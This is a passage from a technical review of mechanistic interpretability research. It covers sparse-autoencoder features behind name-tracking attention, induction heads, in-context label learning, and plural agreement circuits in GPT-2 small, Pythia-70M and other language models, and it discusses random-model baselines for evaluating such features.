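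The eight pairs explain 62% of the variance in this path's scores across 100 prompts. Terms that involve an SAE error explain about 15%, so the readable part of the path is much larger than the unexplained part. These figures describe one path between two heads and don't measure how much of the model's final answer depends on it. The analysis also only breaks down existing scores, since the researchers did not remove the eight pairs to see whether head 9.9 then attended elsewhere.

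Other evidence comes from the SAE-free circuits of Franco and colleagues, in which the same connection leads head 9.9 to the answer on S-first prompts. They also compared the combined query signals that head 9.9 receives in the two name orders, using one representative circuit for each order. The cosine similarity was negative, so the signals point partly in opposite directions, as expected if the same signal raises attention to the name after "and" in one order and lowers it in the other.

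### Two accounts of IO-first prompts

Ge et al. and Kissane et al. agree that on S-first prompts, the model encodes that "and" came after "John", attends to the name after "and", and copies "Mary".

The two accounts differ on IO-first prompts, where the answer comes before "and". Ge and colleagues describe another active search, in which the final "to" attends to "Mary" because it is a center entity, the first mention of a name that seems important. The eight feature pairs instead lower attention to "John", which leaves "Mary" as the remaining candidate without a search.

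Both descriptions could be correct, because the two studies looked in different places. Kissane and colleagues broke down only the score for the second name. A feature that drew attention to "Mary" in an IO-first prompt would act on the first name, which their calculation did not cover. Ge and colleagues' method has the opposite bias. It discards nodes that count against the answer and then explains why the important heads attend where they do, so it is well suited to finding a feature that attracts attention to "Mary" but could easily miss one that repels attention from "John".

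The two accounts can make different predictions when the text includes a third name. Suppose an earlier sentence mentions Anna before "Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". If the model treats Anna as important, both a search for important names and lower attention to "John" leave "Anna" and "Mary" as candidates. If Anna appears only in passing, the search should still favor "Mary", whereas inhibition alone gives no reason to prefer either name. Blocking the center-entity features in the keys at "Mary" would test this more directly.

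The vaguer signals that Franco and colleagues found on IO-first prompts match neither account closely, so they don't settle the matter.

### Later prompts and other models

Some later work changed the IOI prompts but kept the names joined by "and". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) repeats the correct name once or twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before the second "John". This tests whether the circuit depends on only one name being repeated.

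The "and" account may help explain why such prompts are difficult. Wang and colleagues found that an extra mention of "Mary" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name far more often, and that the S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". In an S-first prompt, "John" first appears before "and", and "Mary" first appears after it. Repeating "John" should therefore raise attention to "Mary", while repeating "Mary" should lower it. If the S-inhibition heads copy both signals, the signals partly cancel. Patching the layer-5 and layer-6 outputs only at the second "Mary" would test this.

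Work in several languages gives indirect evidence on whether the word "and" itself matters. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language within each order. Name-order signals therefore seem to be partly shared between languages that use different words for "and", which fits a general signal for joined pairs better than one tied to an English word. The grouping by language shows that some signals are language-specific. The study used a different model and did not remove or replace the conjunction.

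They found the same pattern across languages in Gemma-2-2B. The signals there were harder to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, 31% passed a statistical test of whether their label fits, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small.

Mamba, an architecture that has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running hidden state, appears to solve the task differently. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a 370-million-parameter version shifts each name one position ahead and performs the key operations in layer 39.

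## What features say about induction heads and copying from context

In the name task, head 5.5 attends like an ordinary induction head, but later heads use its output to tell two names apart. On most text, induction heads have the simpler function of predicting that a sequence will repeat. Head-level work had not explained why a model needs so many of them. Kissane and colleagues studied this question with the SAEs they had used on the name task, as part of a survey of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

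### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

For each head, the researchers ranked the features in its layer by the share of each feature's direction that belonged to that head. They then read the texts that activated the top ten features and judged whether those features had anything in common.

| Top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 (9.7%) |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 (5.5%) |
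| Two clear groups | 4 (2.7%) |
| Several unrelated roles | 118 (81.9%) |

The estimate that at least 90% of heads have several roles includes every head outside the first row. If the eight near misses also have only one role, the figure falls to 85%. Kissane and colleagues call the 90% figure a lower bound because examining only ten features per head can easily miss a role.

The figure could also be too high. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and promote related words, but the annotator counted several roles because the topics were unrelated. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one head is active on multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue, with different features each time. The head's key weights map several of these features close together, as if they all meant "this content is relevant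 here". The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single role. Features that look unrelated to a reader therefore don't prove that a head has several roles.

The best evidence in the survey concerns head 10.2. Some of its features copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and others complete web addresses. Kissane and colleagues wrote prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks, which confirms the two roles without using an SAE.

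### The "board" feature

The most closely examined induction feature comes from GELU-2L, a two-layer model. The feature activates when "black" appears again after "blackboard", and it promotes "board".

Kissane and colleagues tested how specific the "board" feature is by comparing its activations with a simple rule that picks out tokens followed by "board" earlier in the text. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, but weak ones included many false positives. They suggest this is because the rule misses inexact repeats and because a dictionary of 16,384 features is too small for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

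To test sensitivity, they looked for places where the rule held but the feature was inactive. They found 68 in a million tokens and read them all. In these cases "board" was clearly not the next word, often because the text contained a stronger match for another token. We can't calculate a miss rate from the 68 cases without knowing how many the feature caught.

Two further checks tested other interpretations of the feature. On repeated random tokens, it activated only when "board" was the next token to be repeated, so it isn't a general sign of repetition. It also stayed inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" with no earlier "board" to copy. It activated once the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

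Induction head 1.6 accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's strength, mostly by copying from earlier "board" tokens. When the researchers removed the feature across 10 million tokens, 82% of the increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

A search for similar features then found 586 more that come mainly from head 1.6. Of these, 450 passed a test for induction on their own token, compared with 3 of 500 features in a control group.

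The "board" feature is a new label for one case of general copying. A head that copies any token must write something different for each one, so we would expect an SAE to assign separate features to common tokens. Luger and colleagues note that such dictionaries split copying into many features even where a single behavior might be the better description. The 450 features are therefore not evidence of 450 separate mechanisms.

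### Long and short prefixes

Kissane and colleagues used features to compare two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 activated on texts where at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. This suggested that head 5.1 needs a long matching prefix, whereas head 5.5 needs only one matching token.

For example, suppose a text contains "the red car". If "the red" appears later, two tokens match, but if "a red" appears instead, only "red" matches. On this hypothesis, head 5.5 should attend to "car" in both cases and head 5.1 only in the first.

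The researchers tested this without SAEs by measuring how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. In random text, they varied the length of the repeated prefix. In real text with long matches, they replaced the second-to-last token before the prediction, so that only the last token still matched.

| Text | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one matching token | Below 0.3 | About 0.7 |
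| Random, two or more matching tokens | Above 0.7 | Higher still |
| Real, after cutting a long match to one token | 0.05, down from 0.55 | 0.43 |

Two other measurements were consistent with this. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct token's score rose sharply with longer prefixes, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. In a random sample of ordinary text, head 5.1 attended mostly to tokens with a long match, and head 5.5 mostly to tokens with a one-token match.

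The standard test on repeated random text could not have revealed this. From the second repeated token onwards, every prediction has a prefix of at least two tokens, so both heads score well.

The division also fits two earlier results. Wang and colleagues' name circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1. In their example sentence, a different token comes before each "John", so only one token matches. In Ge and colleagues' WebM sentence, both "in" and "Web" repeat, and the copying ran mostly through head 5.1.

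An earlier study had already found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model. The new finding is that induction heads in GPT-2 small have different roles. This refines the account of induction heads by specifying when each one acts, and it partly answers whether they are redundant. But the finding covers only two heads and doesn't explain how head 5.1 checks the second token.

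### SAEs on queries and keys

In *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, Farrell found no clear difference between GPT-2 small's induction heads. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Farrell compared head 5.1 with head 5.7, not with 5.5. The comparison was also brief, and Farrell ran out of time in the two-week project to investigate further.

The methods also examine different parts of a head. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so their features activate on texts where a head has already found something to copy. Reading those texts shows what the successful cases have in common. Farrell trained SAEs on the query and key vectors of single heads and found mostly features of the form "I am X" for queries and "I follow X" for keys. Two heads could share these features but differ in whether one match is enough.

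The SAEs for GPT-2 small's heads were also poor, often with about 85% of their features never activating. On "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", head 5.1 gave 0.63 of its attention to "urs", but the attention pattern Farrell rebuilt from features gave it only 0.13.

In that example, head 5.1 attends strongly even though only "D" matches exactly. "D" follows "Mrs" the first time and "Mr" the second. The head may treat "Mr" as a near match for "Mrs", or it may usually, but not always, need a long matching prefix. Replacing "Mr" with an unrelated word would help distinguish these explanations.

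The approach worked better in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. When the induction head used reconstructed queries and keys, the model predicted "urs" with a probability of 0.88. Removing the single feature for "I follow D" from the keys reduced this to 0.008, while keeping only that feature, out of about a hundred active ones, gave 0.78. This is direct evidence for the known two-head mechanism, but it doesn't add a new step to that mechanism.

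### What counts as a match

In larger models, induction heads can match on more than the token itself. Luger and colleagues found that some early heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku copy after literal repeats, while heads in the middle layers also match translations, antonyms and corresponding positions in two lists.

One such head matches rhymes. At the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so it differs only in where it attends. A standard induction score would miss this match because "gleam" had not appeared before.

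Kamath and colleagues found that meaning can also affect the earlier step, in which a token receives information about the one before it. In their "Aunt Sally" example, some heads carry the information "the previous token was Aunt" to "Sally". The attention scores of these heads come mainly from first-name features at "Sally" matching features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr". A head that attended to the previous token based on position alone would not need this match. The researchers did not examine the effect of position, so it could also contribute.

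In a longer prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", two matches contribute separately to the score for "Sue". "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matches itself.

Adding up separate matches is one way that a head like 5.1 could require a long prefix. Suppose each matching token adds 3 to the score for the right token, and the only alternative has a score of 4.5. The head's attention to the right token is then

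$$\frac{e^{3n}}{e^{3n} + e^{4.5}}$$

where $n$ is the number of matches. One match gives 0.18 and two give 0.82, so a steady rise in the score produces a jump in attention. Nobody has tested whether head 5.1 works this way. The earlier causal scrubbing results offer some support, since the explanation of a two-layer model improved when its queries and keys could use the last three tokens.

Finding the matches automatically is harder. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic in 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of query and key features. Whatever the size of the dictionary, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some were for surnames, some for directions, and some for syllables inside words starting with C or K. The reconstructions were not accurate with a reasonable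 number of active features, so the 1,000 figure may reflect a limit of the method. The researchers said their biggest open question was why models attend where they do. SAEs on attention outputs did not help answer it, and many of the features they added to attribution graphs were easy to guess.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports that we still lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It looks for small groups of directions that queries and keys share and that people can interpret.

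It is also unclear whether a single head is the right unit for induction. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes induction heads as parts of feature circuits that span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues found some evidence that features are spread across heads. They trained a version of the transcoder that can move information between tokens through any mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. But the induction features still relied mainly on known induction heads, and Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behavior can be understood only by considering several heads together.

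### Learning labels from examples

Induction can also help a model learn a task from its prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that list sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each compliment, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. They traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B do this using attention heads, MLP blocks and directions fitted by comparing sets of prompts, without training an SAE.

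In Qwen3-4B, the main groups of heads are as follows.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 16 | Detect that a label has appeared before |
| Writers | About 20 | Store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it |
| Query heads | 2 | Write the class of the new sentence at the final token |
| Readers | About 90 | Attend to labels with a matching class and copy them |
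| Brakes | 24 | Lower the score of the most recent label |

The readers are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token. Gao and Gao showed this by changing the labels and sentences separately and measuring the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 carried 86% of this effect. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, of which 2.35 passed through the keys in the same layers. The readers therefore use the class to select which label to attend to, and then copy that label.

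The circuit also has a gate. When no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. A repeated label activates a direction at the final token that shifts the readers' attention from the first token toward the labels. The duplicate-token heads account for about half of this signal, and the source of the other half is unknown. The gate counts as a new step under the three-way test, and the researchers found it without a dictionary.

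Their results suggest that models also have so many similar heads because each one directly adds only a little to the answer. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing 17 of the 20 strongest readers caused a loss of 0.89 nats on one set of prompts, and quadrupling the output of the other three only reduced that loss to 0.46. The removed heads must have contributed something that these three could not supply.

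### The unexplained part for rare labels

Gao and Gao tested how much of the behavior their circuit covers by replacing the output of every head outside it at the final token. A 79-head version kept about 60% of the margin, both for common invented labels such as "foo" and for rare ones such as "zorp". For rare labels, the full margin was 1.14 nats, and the unnamed heads in the first 20 layers accounted for 0.29 nats of the drop.

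Gao and Gao expected to find early heads that attend to the labels and carry a feature for the type of label. They removed each of the 640 early heads in turn, and only one removal lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats. The four most influential heads they examined attended mostly to the new sentence or to the arrows between sentences and labels. Removing all four lowered the margin by only 0.06 nats on rare labels. They dropped their hypothesis and concluded that the early contribution was the sum of hundreds of tiny effects.

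They later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. The circuit then scored higher than the full model on rare labels, and the damage from removing the other early heads fell to 0.17 nats. Much of the gap therefore came from heads they had not yet identified. The high score also means the circuit still leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

Features could help explain the remainder, but these results don't show that they are needed. If hundreds of heads each write a little of the same signal, an SAE trained on a layer's combined output could represent that signal as one feature, while testing heads one at a time would find almost nothing. A fitted direction could also capture the signal if researchers knew which prompts to compare, as they did for the gate. If the tiny effects have nothing in common, neither method will find a single part that explains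 the remainder.

The test also left the label tokens untouched, so a feature for rare labels could exist at those tokens without appearing in the gap. One could look for it by training SAEs on the early layers, removing features that are active only with rare labels, and checking whether the margin falls for "zorp" but not for "foo".

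## Changing single number features one at a time

Marks and colleagues used gradient estimates to build their agreement graph for Pythia-70M, and the graph doesn't show what the features at "that" pass on to the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the same model by changing one feature at a time. They take pairs of prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and set a feature's strength in one prompt to its strength in the other. They then measure how much this changes later features and the choice of verb.

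They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and on the embedding and unembedding matrices at either end of the model. The embedding matrix holds each token's starting vector. The unembedding matrix holds another vector for each token, and the model scores a possible next token by how well the final residual stream matches that vector. A feature of the embedding matrix therefore shows how the model encodes a token before it takes context into account, while a feature of the unembedding matrix shows what a group of possible next tokens has in common.

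Three of the four sentence types come from Marks and colleagues: agreement across a relative clause, across a prepositional phrase, and within a relative clause. The fourth consists of 200 new pairs with a longer clause, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

### From thousands of features to a short list

Swapping every feature at every token would take too much computing, so Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for features whose strengths barely overlap between singular and plural prompts. They measured the overlap with Cliff's delta,

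$$\delta = P(b_{\text{pl}} > b_{\text{sg}}) - P(b_{\text{pl}} < b_{\text{sg}})$$

where $b_{\text{pl}}$ and $b_{\text{sg}}$ are the feature's strengths in a random plural prompt and a random singular one. Delta is 1 if every plural value is higher than every singular value, −1 if every one is lower, and near 0 if the two groups are mixed together. The researchers kept features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. Leaving ties aside, 0.7 means that the plural value is higher in 85% of random pairings.

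A second screen used gradients to predict each feature's effect on the verb. At each token, it kept the 100 features with the most positive predicted effects and the 100 with the most negative. Both screens suit signals concentrated in a few features. They would miss a signal spread thinly over hundreds of features, like the one Gao and Gao encountered with rare labels.

To measure the choice of verb, the researchers used 367 pairs of singular and plural forms. A single pair is risky because a feature for the progressive, as in "is running", could look like a number feature if the only verbs tested were "is" and "are". Both forms had to be single tokens, and the word had to be a verb in more than 75% of its uses, which excludes ambiguous words like "houses". The core of the score is

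$$\sum_v w_v \ln\frac{P(v_{\text{sg}})}{P(v_{\text{pl}})}, \qquad w_v = \frac{-1}{\ln\big(P_0(v_{\text{sg}}) + P_0(v_{\text{pl}})\big)}$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for a verb form after the swap and $P_0$ its probability before. A pair with a total probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and a pair with 0.0001 gets 0.11. Likely verbs therefore count for more without drowning out the others. Unlikely verbs are noisy: after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a slightly higher probability than "shoot".

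Two further factors reduce the score if a swap changes how likely a particular verb is, or how likely the model is to produce a verb at all. A swap scores well only if it changes the verb's form and leaves the rest of the prediction mostly unchanged.

### The strength of one connection

Suppose $e$ is the strength of some later feature. To test whether an earlier feature affects it, the researchers run the plural prompt with the earlier feature at its singular value, and compute

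$$\text{strength} = \frac{e_{\text{swapped}} - e_{\text{pl}}}{e_{\text{sg}} - e_{\text{pl}}}$$

A strength of 1 means this swap alone moves the later feature all the way to its singular value, and 0 means the swap has no effect. The same formula works in the other direction, starting from the singular prompt. Replacing $e$ with the verb score gives a feature's effect on the choice of verb.

One such connection runs from 0:mlp:134 (feature 134 of the layer-0 MLP block) at the subject to 5:attn:966 at the last token. The first feature is strong on plural nouns such as "dogs", and the second, a layer-5 attention feature, promotes plural verbs. In relative-clause sentences, setting 0:mlp:134 to its value from the singular prompt produced an average strength of 0.75. For example, if 5:attn:966 had a value of 8 in the plural prompt and 0 in the singular one, the swap would reduce it to 2, because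 (2 − 8) / (0 − 8) = 0.75.

The researchers kept a feature if its strength on the verb score was above 0.2 in at least one direction, and kept a connection between two such features by the same rule. They also dropped a direct connection if its strength fell below 0.2 when they held the features in between at their normal values. Each remaining connection reflects a change they actually made, unlike the edges in the attribution graph.

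### Plural as the marked number

In the three shorter sentence types, all the noun features that mattered were strong for plural nouns and weak for singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov call this a privative code, in which the plural has a mark and the singular lacks it. Features with the opposite pattern appeared only in the long-clause sentences.

An SAE's feature strengths are mostly zero or positive, so a separate signal for singular nouns should have appeared as its own feature. But an SAE measures features from a baseline, its bias, and singular nouns could lack a feature only because they lie close to that baseline, so evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE is useful. Yao and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-1B that respond to plural subjects but respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) had similarly found that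 a recurrent network, an older design without attention heads, needed explicit evidence from the subject for a plural verb but not for a singular one.

This doesn't settle which verb form a model prefers overall. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium preferred the right verb more strongly after plural subjects. That had suggested a plural default, but a strong plural mark could produce the same result in a model whose default is singular.

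Pythia-70M has several plural features even in its embedding matrix, and they divide nouns by topic: one is strongest on people and organizations, another on physical objects, and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion. Eight embedding features passed the threshold in relative-clause sentences. Setting any one of them to its singular value moved the verb score 20–64% of the way to singular. Those effects add up to 360%, so they can't be separate shares of one signal. Adding the plural value of a single feature to a singular noun moved the score only 3–21% of the way to plural, and these effects add up to 79%.

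One possible explanation is that later steps respond only when most of the plural signal is present, so losing one feature has a large effect but gaining one has little. The features also overlap. 0:mlp:134 and another noun feature, 0:mlp:829, had nearly identical connections, so Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some single features into several.

In every sentence type, the most important step at the output was suppressing wu:3016, an unembedding feature that promotes singular verbs such as "delivers" and "learns". This feature is active by default when the model is about to produce a verb, and plural features at the subject reduce its activation, directly or through other features. Another unembedding feature promotes plural verbs, including "sont" in French and "são" in Portuguese, but it mattered less. The study doesn't explain what activates wu:3016, which would require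 comparing these prompts with ones that don't call for a verb.

### Two routes across a clause

Solinsky and Pakhomov call their routes "1-hop" and "2-hop", after the number of times attention moves the information to another token. The table shows the main features for "The athlete that the managers like" and its plural version.

| Feature | Token | Stronger when the subject is | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
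| 0:mlp:134 | "athlete" / "athletes" | Plural | Starts both routes |
| 5:attn:966 | "like" | Plural | Promotes plural verbs (direct route) |
| 2:attn:1119 | "that" | Singular | Inhibits 4:attn:429 |
| 2:attn:4007 | "that" | Plural | Promotes 4:attn:429 |
| 4:attn:429 | "like" | Plural | Promotes plural verbs (two-step route) |

The two-step route works partly by removing inhibition. After "athlete", feature 2:attn:1119 is active at "that" and inhibits the plural-verb feature 4:attn:429 at "like". After "athletes", the plural features at the noun inhibit 2:attn:1119, so 4:attn:429 can become active and push the model towards "do". Feature 2:attn:4007 also pushes the model towards "do", but not by removing an inhibitor.

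The double negative appeared in all three sentence types that have words between the subject and the verb. It also shows that the plural-only code applies to nouns but not to every later step. At "that", the model has a feature for a singular subject, even though the noun itself has no singular feature that matters in these sentences. The feature at "that" seems to be on by default, and a plural noun switches it off.

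When the verb directly follows its subject, the model uses many of the same verb features, plus some from the layer-4 MLP block that appear only in this case.

### What the features at "that" carry

Marks and colleagues had labelled their features at "that" as detectors for the start of a clause or phrase. Those labels did not describe how the features vary with the subject's number.

The swaps show that one feature at "that" indicates a singular subject and another indicates a plural one, and that they have opposite effects on the same later feature. Both met the rule for inclusion, so changing either one alone, with the noun unchanged, must also shift the verb score. This is close to the direct test that the attribution graph lacked. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that neurons at the preposition also carry some of the number signal, so this intermediate step after the subject isn't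 unique to one small model.

The result suggests that the route carries the subject's number. Its features look more like a temporary record of that number than boundary detectors that help attention find the right place, though they could be both. In all the sentences with separated subjects and verbs, the token after the subject is a preposition or a word that opens a clause, so the data can't distinguish a feature for "just after a plural subject" from one for "a clause has opened after a plural subject". To help separate these, one could measure 2:attn:1119 and 2:attn:4007 on sentences with only an adverb after the subject, or on "The man I saw yesterday", where the clause begins without "that".

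The two studies used different dictionaries, so it is also uncertain whether they found the same features. Comparing the features' directions would answer this. Another test, which needs no dictionary, is to patch the whole layer-2 attention output at "that" from a plural prompt into a singular one and check whether the model's verb prediction shifts towards the plural.

### Interference from the main subject

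In the long-clause sentences, 4:attn:429 is active throughout the clause when the main subject is plural. It resembles the number trackers that Marks and colleagues reported in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-70M. This activity can interfere with verb agreement when the clause contains its own verb. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb belongs to "minister" and should be singular, but 4:attn:429 is mildly active because of "lawyers". Removing the feature from the last token strengthened the model's preference for singular verbs and eliminated much of the interference.

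The reverse case, "The lawyer that the ministers", causes less trouble. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this to the two-step route, which promotes plural verbs more effectively than singular ones.

It isn't clear how far this explanation extends to other models. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven models from four families, none of them Pythia. The incorrect "were" had lower surprisal after "The slogan on the posters" than after "The slogan on the poster", by an average of 2.4 bits. With a plural subject and a singular distractor, the effect was only about 0.4 bits. One would expect this asymmetry if the models mark plural nouns but not singular ones. But when the distractor was the main subject and the verb was inside a relative clause, as with the lawyers and the minister, the results differed markedly between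 models. A route found in Pythia-70M may therefore explain the interference in that model but not in the others.

### Embedding features in two larger models

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the embedding matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to see whether larger models mark the plural in the same way, then swapped each embedding feature in turn. The table gives the results for the strongest feature in each model. The first number is the effect on the verb score of giving a plural noun the value the feature has for singular nouns, and the second is the effect of the reverse swap.

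| Sentence type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a relative clause | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| Within a relative clause | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

The value of 1.10 means that the altered plural prompt favored singular verbs slightly more than the real singular prompt did.

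The results largely supported plural marking. Across the three models, only one relevant embedding feature was stronger for singular nouns. It was in Llama, mattered only within a relative clause, and had a strength of 0.32 in both directions. The larger models had fewer relevant features, with one to three per sentence type compared with seven or eight in Pythia.

The original asymmetry appears in Pythia and Gemma, where removing the plural from a plural noun has a larger effect than adding it to a singular one, but it reverses for Llama's main feature. If that feature carries most of Llama's plural signal, adding it could be enough to make a noun plural. But Gemma also has one dominant feature and still shows the original asymmetry, so this can't be the whole explanation.

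These tests show how the larger models encode nouns before any context, but not whether either model has the two-step route or the double negative, or suppresses a default singular verb.

### A strong feature that the model doesn't use

Setting feature 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70M by hand at the end of a relative clause strongly promoted the plural forms of many verbs, across many sentences, which made the feature seem an obvious part of the mechanism. In ordinary runs, however, its activation follows the number of the noun inside the clause. In "The athlete that the managers like", it responds to "managers", but the next verb has to agree with "athlete".

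The feature can change the verb, but the model doesn't use it to make the verb agree with the main subject. It could push the model towards the wrong form, since it promotes plural verbs whenever the inner noun is plural. The attribution graph can't reveal this, and neither can swapping singular and plural subjects, because the swaps leave the inner noun unchanged.

When researchers choose a feature's value themselves, they often risk misjudging what it represents, because a large enough push along almost any relevant direction may change the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a feature must also take clearly different values in ordinary text depending on the property it supposedly represents. The Cliff's delta screen excludes features that do not.

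### Features that gradients missed

The researchers also tested how well gradients predict the effect of a full swap. They searched the 60 candidates with the largest gradient effects for features that could reverse the verb's number. In sentences like "The man in the park", they found three plural-noun features in the layer-0 MLP block. Within relative clauses they found only one of the three, although full swaps showed that the other two also had strong effects there.

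This is one of the places where Marks and colleagues needed ten-point gradients. The problem was worse in the larger models, where gradient screening missed important embedding features, probably because gradients shrink as they pass back to the early layers. For Pythia-70M, a full search of the embedding matrix found nothing new. The circuits still depend on gradient screening in every other part of the model, so they may be missing features.

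The long-clause sentences produced so many important features that Solinsky and Pakhomov could not draw the circuit. All the features were at the same three tokens as before (the subject, "that" and the last token), so the general route seems to be the same. But this was the only sentence type with singular noun features in Pythia. The rule that only plurals have a mark comes from the circuits that were simple enough to draw, and it may partly reflect how short the sentences for those circuits were.

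### SAEs that fit an untrained model

The SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance in nearly all of Pythia-70M's activations. SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the model did about equally well. That copy can't do agreement or anything else useful, so a good fit is weak evidence that the features reflect what the model has learned.

Solinsky and Pakhomov calculate that an SAE could explain only about 6% of the variance if the activations were purely random. That figure is too low, because an SAE can keep the 32 largest of each vector's 512 coordinates, which would capture about a third of the variance. The variance actually explained is still far higher, probably because text has structure, with some tokens appearing much more often than others, and even random weights preserve some of that structure.

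*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. SAEs for trained and random models often had similar reconstruction scores, and a language model could explain their features about equally well. The explanations differed more in quality for small models such as Pythia-70M. Features from random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

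The plural features are more credible than the overall fit alone would suggest. An untrained embedding matrix gives each token an independent random vector, so a feature that picks out hundreds of plural nouns is very unlikely to arise by chance. Connections between features also seem to reflect training. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the computation linking one set of features to the next is always much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights.

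Interventions are better evidence than variance explained, but they also need a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better for editing the model's behavior in only 20.

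Solinsky and Pakhomov tried to explain why attention goes to the subject, and compared their results with a random baseline. Head 5 in layer 5 carries 56% of the connection from 0:mlp:134 to 5:attn:966. When they removed features one at a time from this head's query, 11.0% of the removals weakened the connection by more than half, compared with 11.6% for random directions. The SAEs for queries and keys fit exceptionally well, but their features were no better than random directions at identifying what guides the head.

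SAEs on the heads' value vectors, which carry the information a head copies, were more useful. In relative-clause sentences, a single value feature accounted for more than half the effect in about 54% of the connections. The random-direction test would be worth repeating on these features and on the plural features at the noun, to measure how much of their effect is specific to them.

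## Checking IOI features against known variables

A random baseline can show that a feature does better than noise. In the IOI task, researchers can also compare features with known variables, because Wang and colleagues' circuit revealed which facts about a prompt the model uses: the name it should output, the repeated name, and the order of the two.

### A dictionary built from the circuit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described every IOI prompt by three variables. IO is the correct name, S is the repeated name, and Pos records whether the prompt is IO-first or S-first. They then approximated the activations of each head in GPT-2 small's name circuit as

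$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over all prompts and each $u$ is the direction for that variable's value in prompt $p$. The direction for "Mary" as the correct name is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}\big] - \bar{a}$$

If one coordinate averages 2 over all prompts and 5 over prompts with the answer "Mary", the direction for "Mary" has a value of 3 in that coordinate. These directions form a supervised dictionary. It has the same form as an SAE's, but the researchers decide in advance what each feature means. It is also simpler because each direction always has the same strength, which suits facts that are either true or false of a prompt.

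The method is unlikely to find a variable that isn't there. If a head's activations contain no linear trace of a variable, the variable's directions shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows. Describing prompts by their first, second and third names instead gave a poor approximation, but the three variables are not the only description that works. Giving each name separate directions for first and second place produced nearly the same reconstructions.

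### Reconstruction, control and labels

Makelov and colleagues used the supervised dictionary as a benchmark for SAEs in three tests.

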